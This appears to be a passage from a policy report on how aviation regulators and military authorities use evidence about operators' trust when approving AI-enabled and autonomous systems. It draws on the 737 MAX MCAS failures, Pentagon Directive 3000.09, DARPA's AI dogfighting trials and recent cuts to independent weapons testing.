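The FAA is also concerned that the draft joint standard focuses more on how a company develops a model than on how the deployed model performs. This is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a network that has learned the wrong cue. But tests of the finished network cover only some of its possible inputs, and a review of the data used to develop it may reveal a gap that the tests also have.

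Hardware can also be an obstacle. Flaherty explains in *AI certification* that graphics chips, which run many neural networks, contain code that their makers treat as a trade secret, with 650 kilobytes of it in one chip. An applicant who cannot examine that code will struggle to predict how the chip behaves in heat or cold, so the current advice is to use programmable chips that are easier to inspect.

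### What regulators ask about the people

EASA uses "AI trustworthiness" to mean a property of the system and its development. Its framework has four parts: an analysis of safety, security and ethics; assurance of the learned component; human factors; and measures to reduce any risk that remains because nobody can fully explain the model. These measures can include a simpler monitor with a fallback, as in runtime assurance. A system could satisfy much of this framework before any pilot has decided whether to trust it.

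The human-factors part starts with explanations, which EASA wants to be clear, valid and timely, with a suitable amount of detail. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should notify the crew before doing so, because the gear affects how the aircraft flies. In an urgent situation, the explanation may have to be short or come afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as explanation.

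The most useful objective for safety among these is that users should be able to judge from an explanation whether the system's decision is appropriate. A tester could check this by planting errors, as described earlier for flight-planning aids.

EASA asks much more of Level 2 systems that collaborate closely with a person. Such a system should be able to share its view of the situation, propose a better plan and accept the user's rejection of it. It should also detect poor decisions by the user when time is short, perhaps from stress in the voice. EASA admits that current technology may not be ready for some of its objectives. The objective of detecting poor decisions also needs a limit on false alarms, since a system that often interrupts good decisions would distract the user when there is little time to act.

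Part of the proposed ethics assessment concerns the system's influence on its users. EASA says a Level 2 system must bear no risk of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating the user. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides from November 2025, lists loss of skill among the ethical risks and moves overreliance to the human-factors guidance. Overreliance fits better there because engineers can measure it in a trial.

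EASA also asks for records of what happens in service. These would help airlines monitor how crews use the system, developers detect when conditions drift from the training data, and investigators reconstruct accidents. The records should cover the system's interactions with its users as well as its inputs and outputs, so they could show how often crews accept its recommendations.

### Where users' trust appears

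Trust comes up repeatedly in EASA's guidance, but mostly as an aim or as background.

| Where it appears | What EASA writes about it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| List of challenges for machine learning | The guidance should help users to trust AI | Design aim |
| Reasons for explanations | They contribute to building users' trust | Design aim |
| Note on explainability and trust | Experience, training, reliability and predictability all affect trust | Background |
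| Objective on the detail of explanations | Applicants should take into account users' general trust in the system | Input to a design requirement |
| Timing of explanations | An explanation after an action can reinforce trust | Design aim |
| Spoken conversation with the system | It can build trust if the answers are relevant, clear and timely | Background |
| September 2026 paper | Users may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs | Safety concern |

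The objective on detail comes closest to making trust a requirement. It applies to the design of explanations, and sets no minimum level of trust and no method for measuring it. EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who do not may want more. That is probably true, but designing by that rule would be risky, because the pilots who trust a faulty planner most would receive the least information for catching its mistakes.

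The accompanying note is more careful, recognising that some explanations, such as a warning that the system has malfunctioned, should not raise trust. It also warns that users may switch a system off if it interacts poorly with them or is unreliable.

Users' behaviour could affect approval in another way under EASA's September 2026 paper, which holds that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how heavily the system is relied on. A software tool that an aviation organisation uses may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. The same reasoning applied to a cockpit aid would require evidence that pilots check its advice. In NASA's trial of the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, pilots often did not check the planner's advice.

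EASA has measured trust directly in an opinion survey. Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* reports that aviation professionals rated their acceptance, trust and comfort for eight hypothetical uses of AI. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and two-thirds rejected at least one use. The answers may help EASA see which proposals will meet resistance, but they are not evidence of how the systems perform, because no respondent had used them.

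None of the seven principles of the FAA roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, concerns users' trust. One principle is to avoid treating AI as a person and to hold the people who design and develop it accountable.

### Crew error and assumed pilot response

Regulators had rules about pilots' behaviour long before they considered machine learning. The European rule for large aeroplanes is CS 25.1302, and the FAA's has the same number. EASA explains that the first three parts of the rule aim to prevent errors by making the flight deck easy to use, and the fourth requires the design to help crews detect and recover from the errors they still make. EASA considers the rule an adequate basis for Level 1 AI but expects to need more for Level 2.

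The guidance for CS 25.1302 treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict, so applicants evaluate designs with pilots and do not have to calculate an error rate. For air traffic controllers, European rules require a safety assessment to cover the people affected by a change, but contain no specific human-factors requirements for equipment design.

The authorities' system-safety guidance also lets an applicant assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if they have enough time, do not need exceptional skill or strength, and can still carry out their other safety tasks. This assumption can lower the failure's severity classification, and so reduce the amount of analysis the authority requires. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

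### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, a function called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could activate repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it promptly with actions they already knew.

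The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that a real failure set off. A US House committee later found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

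A few seconds' delay by the pilot made a large difference because MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees in one activation. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, and one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5. If the pilot countered the movement but left the electric trim on, MCAS could soon start again.

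Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabiliser enough by hand at the speed they were flying. The assumption was therefore wrong about both how soon pilots would recognise the problem and what they could physically do.

Measuring pilots' trust in MCAS would not have revealed the danger, because Boeing had left the system out of their manuals and so most pilots had no opinion of it. A trial in which ordinary airline crews faced a failed sensor and all the resulting alerts would have been much more informative.

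Before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once per event, and never to push the nose down harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training, which regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe evaluated with airline pilots of varying experience. The redesign mattered at least as much as the training because it reduced what the crew had to do.

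The Safety Board asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider how all the alerts from a failure would affect pilots' responses. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about those responses. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

### What authorities have approved and researchers have shown

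In the clearest American example of a learned component, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needs much more computing power. It is level D software because a bad recommendation would have little effect and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins gave the FAA details of the network, its training data, its operating limits and its test results, and the two then agreed on a means of compliance in an approved issue paper, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins. The agreement settles what evidence the FAA will accept but does not approve an installed product.

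The same 2025 paper predicted the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of that year, but EASA's September 2026 account of its work mentions none. The June 2026 research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* likewise describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.

Air traffic management has also started with systems that advise people. Flaherty describes an FAA framework whose first test case helps controllers choose which runways to use. In September 2026 the FAA put an AI-based airspace management system into service, and Grosvenor and colleagues report that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

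The taxiway warning system that Pai analysed shows how an assumed pilot response can affect the requirements for a learned component. The neural network has to recognise a "No Entry" sign within 85 metres, while the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the design allows for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking at the maximum rate. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to confirm the sign. If distracted pilots needed one second longer, the network would have only about 0.2 seconds, and the warning could come too late even if the developer had measured the network's accuracy perfectly.

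Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that researchers have shown runway-sign recognition to be compatible with conventional development standards up to level C. Their own work addresses more critical functions. They trained neural networks to reproduce the large tables of advisories in simplified versions of ACAS X, then checked every entry and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The networks got at least 97 percent of entries right. For horizontal manoeuvres, the network and stored corrections together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

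The researchers could test every entry in the table, so they avoided the usual problem of unseen cases. This method does not work for a camera, which can produce far too many images to list. The check also shows only that the network matches the table. Other evidence is needed to show whether the table gives good advice and whether pilots follow it.

Garmin's Autoland, the most autonomous function in everyday civil use, does not depend on machine learning. The FAA first approved it in 2020 for a small Piper aircraft. It takes over when the pilot cannot fly, and either a passenger starts it with a button or it starts automatically. It selects an airport using factors such as weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, radios air traffic control, lands and stops the engine. The safety case is unusually favourable because an aircraft with no working pilot would otherwise almost certainly crash.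 The main new risk is unwanted activation, but a pilot who is able to fly can switch the system off.

Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The operator said that both pilots had put on their oxygen masks and were able to fly, but chose to leave Autoland on. It landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The main case for Autoland assumes that nobody is able to fly, but these pilots could have overridden it, so their trust in the system affected the outcome. One success is little evidence of how reliable the system is.

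## How do military authorities use trust evidence?

A civil regulator approves aircraft that other organisations build, buy and fly, but a military service usually approves its own. The US Air Force, for example, chooses and buys an aircraft, flies it with its own crews and decides whether it is airworthy. It can also accept a risk that no civil regulator would tolerate, because going without the aircraft may be more dangerous. It can reduce that risk by restricting use, such as by allowing a new drone to fly only over water until its record improves.

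Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. The greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it, and for the two highest risk levels a representative of the users must formally agree first. This gives users a say, but the representative speaks for a command that may badly want the weapon, and can agree to a risk without trusting the system.

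Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026, shows how the services weigh risk against the mission. Under the memo, commanders should consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy.

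Counting delay as a risk is reasonable. In an invented example, a new gun would prevent one casualty a month at a base but cause 0.2 a month by hitting friendly aircraft. Three more months of testing would cut that to 0.05. The delay would lead to 3 × (1 − 0.2), or 2.4, more casualties, and the improved gun would then save 0.15 a month, so it would take 16 months of use to make up for the delay. If the gun will be obsolete in a year, the base should have it now. However, the figure of 0.2 is an estimate that depends on testing. If the true figure were 1.5, the gun would cause more casualties than it prevented.

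### What the directive on autonomous weapons requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or cyber weapons.

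Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The table shows the directive's main requirements. The right-hand column suggests what evidence about operators could add to each, although the directive does not require such evidence in these terms.

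| Subject | What the directive demands | What evidence about operators could add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, with analysis of unexpected behaviour | Whether operators notice that behaviour |
| Training | Certification that operators have learned what the system can do and how to use it with care and within the law | Whether they can predict when it will do badly |
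| Controls | An interface that trained operators readily understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off | How soon they switch it off when it goes wrong |
| Changes | Checks that critical safety features still work, and further tests of new operating states | Whether operators have noticed the change |
| Monitoring | A way to spot changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures | Whether operators check less as time passes |

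A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings can also trigger a new senior review. Before fielding a weapon, the service must show that it can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming quickly makes faults easier to fix, but every correction creates a new version, and operators' trust was based on the old one.

The directive leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to work overseen by a senior official, rather than setting a failure rate like the civil limit of one in a billion flight hours. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives.

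The directive requires evidence that operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require anyone to measure their trust. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the quoted phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

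Operators' behaviour matters most for weapons that do not need senior review because they count as semi-autonomous. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to engage.

Suppose such a drone proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and the operator approves 98, including nine of the wrong ones. Formally, a person selected every target, but the drone in effect chose almost all of them. Its classification would rest on a human decision that hardly affected the result. The overreliance rate, here 90 percent because the operator approved nine of the ten wrong targets, would show this, while a certificate of training would not. Volunteers in Holbrook's simulated drone missions often changed their answers when a robot disagreed at random,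 which shows that people can defer to a machine in this way.

An operator's decision can also go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may find and attack them individually under the original approval.

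### An update that is overdue

The directive did not change in 2025. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

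The Pentagon had not published a new version of the directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to its policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give its reasons. Congress may therefore learn of a change before the public does.

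The memorandum could push the update in either of two directions. It calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But it also calls for the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, without specifying which barriers are unnecessary. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth in June, concerned that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force.

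NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of military targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. The revision also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

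If that vision becomes practice, testers will need different evidence about operators. When a person approves targets, testers can count how many wrong proposals that person accepts. If the person only monitors the weapon, testers need to know how often they notice a wrong action and whether they still have time to stop it, since a supervisor who takes six seconds to react cannot stop a weapon that strikes in four.

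### Where trust appears in the test guidance

The Pentagon conducts developmental testing while engineers are still building a system, and operational testing with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. DoD Manual 5000.101, the operational-test manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, dates from 9 December 2024 and includes trust among the things to assess. Trust fits naturally into operational testing because testers already watch troops use the system and can compare what the troops say about it with how they use it.

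Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, present a guidebook for developmental testing published that year. They explain that the Pentagon's instructions and manuals set requirements for testers, while guidebooks give details on how to meet them. The guidebook is based on the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI systems. Testers should therefore report their results and also describe a system's capabilities, limits and risks in conditions they have not tried. Suggested tools include mathematical proofs and monitoring a model while it runs.

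Its account of trustworthiness uses Tate's three conditions, so it includes whether people use the system correctly. Operators' trust in the system appears separately, in a table that matches the difficulties of AI to the approvals a system may need. The row on human-machine teaming lists operator trust with explainability, loss of control and unintended engagements. The table identifies operator trust as something for testers to examine, but does not specify how much trust is appropriate.

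The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) was supposed to help with that. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, the university's Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research office launched it in 2023, when no established standards existed for measuring calibrated trust. GovCIO's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* presented it as a pilot.

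CaTE's main publication is a guidebook by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice, dated 11 April 2025 (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). It offers recommendations and observations on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and covers both the system's trustworthiness and its operators' trust in it. Treating the two together makes sense for a weapon because an operator may be the last person able to stop a mistaken attack. Companion guides cover the design of human-machine teams and the testing of how people work with AI.

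The other part of CaTE's work was the Army project on measuring trust in armed robots and drones. Mezzacappa and colleagues reported that the project's first soldier survey did not yet measure trust cleanly. CaTE had set out to supply standards, but by 2025 it had produced useful advice and an instrument that still needed work.

CaTE's current status is unclear. The guidebook and the Army paper both date from 2025, so they can't confirm whether the Pentagon still funds the centre in December 2026. CaTE's guidebook can help a test team plan, but approval for a weapon must come from the officials named in the directive, not from CaTE.

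### A metric for trustworthiness

In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (September 2025), Pomales and Charnetzki proposed a "trustworthiness metric" for the Pentagon's developmental testers. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The metric is a set of checklists about how a team develops an AI system. The test lead fills them in with the programme manager and other specialists, and each answer leads to a recommendation for the test plan.

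The published example covers "derived requirements", the detailed requirements that a programme office draws from its general ones. Its 14 items ask, for instance, whether end users helped to write the requirements, whether the system will keep logs, and whether there is a procedure for deciding when to retrain the model. One item asks whether the developers have defined the limits within which the hardware will perform:

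| Answer | Recommendation to testers |
|---|---|
| Yes | Test up to the defined limits, and note what they mean for use and upkeep |
| No | Test the hardware until it fails, and note what that means for use and upkeep |

Suppose the computer in a drone shuts down at 52 °C. If the developers have set a limit of 50 °C, testers heat it to 50 °C, it passes, and they never learn that the margin is only two degrees. If the developers have set no limit, testers keep heating the computer until it shuts down. The programme without a limit has the worse answer when asked what its limit is, but it learns the temperature at which the computer shuts down. It still has to find out whether 52 °C is typical of all its computers and high enough for use in a desert.

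So a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better evidence about the machine. The checklist records whether somebody wrote down a limit, but only testing shows whether the hardware stays within it. Pomales and Charnetzki want the last assessment done before the team settles its test strategy, which is too early for the score to include most of the test results.

The metric also does not measure users' trust. Two of its 14 items concern users directly, one on whether they were involved in the requirements and the other on whether they have a way to report problems. A team could answer yes to both even if its operators distrust the system.

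The definitions add to the confusion. Pomales and Charnetzki use those of the US standards institute NIST. They define trust as the status of a system in people's minds, which fits the psychological use of the word. But their definition of trustworthiness is about information security, meaning how far a system can be expected to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. A drone could meet this definition and still attack the wrong vehicle.

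The metric is a sensible planning aid. It gives testers who are new to AI a repeatable list of questions, and they can use the answers to decide what to examine. For example, if a team has no procedure for replacing a model, testers should ask the team to demonstrate retraining and redeployment during live testing. "Test-readiness checklist" would be a better name, because someone who saw only a high "trustworthiness" score might think it described the finished weapon.

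Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate the recommendations in pilot projects. A good pilot would check whether programmes with higher scores later have fewer failures in testing, or whether the recommended tests find faults that the usual plan would miss. Until that is done, the score describes only a programme's paperwork and practice.

### Air combat with an AI pilot

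The US research agency DARPA made trust an explicit aim of its Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed AI for dogfights (close-range combat between fighter aircraft). DARPA chose dogfighting partly because pilots who trusted a machine with something so fast and dangerous might also trust it with other tasks.

In August 2020 a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The result measured skill under favourable conditions. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides, and it took head-on gun shots that training rules forbid because they risk a collision. A pilot could reasonably be impressed by the program's shooting but still refuse to fly with it.

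To study trust, researchers at the University of Iowa put pilots in the back seat of an L-29 jet trainer. The pilots managed a simulated battle while, as far as they could tell, an AI flew the aircraft. In the early flights, a safety pilot in front carried out the AI's commands by hand. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses and gaze. A pilot who kept looking up from the battle display to check the manoeuvres presumably trusted the AI less.

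This is a good use of gaze because every look outside takes attention from another task, though a pilot may also look up because a manoeuvre is interesting or because they feel queasy.

The programme then moved to the X-62A, also called VISTA, the modified F-16 that later flew the Guardrails safety tests. The aircraft made 21 test flights with AI in control between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, but DARPA did not disclose who won. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

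For approval, the safety result matters more than the score. It shows that an AI pilot can fight at close range within training rules for a number of flights, but not how often it would break those rules. Even 21 clean flights by one unchanged program would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 13 percent. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign, so the early flights tested different software from the later ones.

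In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, rode in the X-62A during a simulated dogfight and said afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the AI with deciding whether to launch weapons in war. Kendall showed real trust by flying in it. But the flight tested manoeuvring and gave almost no evidence about choosing targets, so his confidence went well beyond what he had seen. An ordinary pilot's report after a demonstration flight could also express trust in abilities that the flight did not test.

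The Air Force plans to field Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was integrating mission software from Collins Aerospace into the YFQ-42A and from Shield AI into the YFQ-44A. These milestones show that the aircraft can fly and accept another company's software, but they do not measure how pilots use the aircraft or how often the software makes a bad decision.

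Interchangeable software raises the same problem as an update that changes which mistakes a system makes. A fighter pilot may learn when an uncrewed wingman needs watching, then fly with an identical-looking aircraft whose software fails in different situations.

### Britain's approach

British rules put more emphasis on naming the person who is accountable for a risk. Before a British military aircraft flies, a senior officer known as a duty holder must be satisfied that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The supporting evidence forms a safety case, a type of assurance case. Evidence about operators' trust could support its claims about how crews will behave, but the duty holder remains personally accountable if those claims are wrong.

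The Ministry of Defence added rules for AI in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and applies the ministry's five ethical principles of 2022. Two of these principles are that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

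Understanding is a better target than trust because more understanding is nearly always an improvement, while more trust may be a mistake. Understanding is also easier to examine, since a tester can ask a drone operator to predict what the drone will do if it loses its satellite signal, and then cut the signal. But Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own interest in acceptance. Its 2022 AI strategy aimed to make British defence the world's most effective and most "trusted" for its size, using "trusted" to refer to reputation.

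### Faster fielding with fewer testers

Supporters of trust evidence can make a good case that it helps sound systems reach the field sooner. If an operator finds a display confusing during development, developers can change it cheaply, but fixing it after delivery may require new software, new tests and retraining. In a December 2025 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in planning purchases and collect users' views throughout development. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

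One concern is that military authorities will try to produce trust rather than just measure it. The Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI strategy named the trust of troops, leaders and the public as its desired end state. A test team working towards that goal may treat a sceptical soldier as a problem to solve, even if the soldier is right. Soldiers also answer questionnaires within a chain of command, so a sergeant may hesitate to report low trust in a drone that a commander has publicly promised to adopt.

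Independent testers are the main protection against this, and the Pentagon has far fewer of them than it did. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the services. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing GAO, gives these figures:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
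| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | −76% |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | −35% |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 | Almost three times as many |

The last row is a rough guide, because it leaves out military staff and some programmes need much more attention than others. But it matches staff accounts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), where those who oversee individual programmes reported having more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The report also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

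Staff also feared that the services might use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, to avoid some operational tests. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route (14 percent), according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Directive 3000.09 requires testing whichever route a weapon takes, but with so few programmes on the list, the services themselves would do most of the checking.

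It also seems unclear whether systems will be monitored after fielding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in service, and four said their system's requirements did not follow the department's responsible-AI tenets. The Pentagon division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The ten projects cannot represent all of the Pentagon's AI work, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody would see operators' habits change or a system's errors increase.

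Pressure to field autonomous systems quickly is growing. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

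In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, those leaders promised to use evidence from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. This is a better standard than a demonstration for visitors or an opinion survey. Combat also exposes weaknesses that no test range reproduces, such as vulnerability to an enemy's new jammer.

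But combat is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. If a drone completes 50 attacks with no unintended engagement, the true rate of such errors could still be almost 6 percent. People may also never discover that a vehicle destroyed in battle was the wrong one.

How military authorities use trust evidence depends largely on who examines it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would also give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. Combining these jobs would let operators' complaints reach engineers sooner, but the people responsible for getting a weapon into use would also judge whether troops' trust in it is justified.
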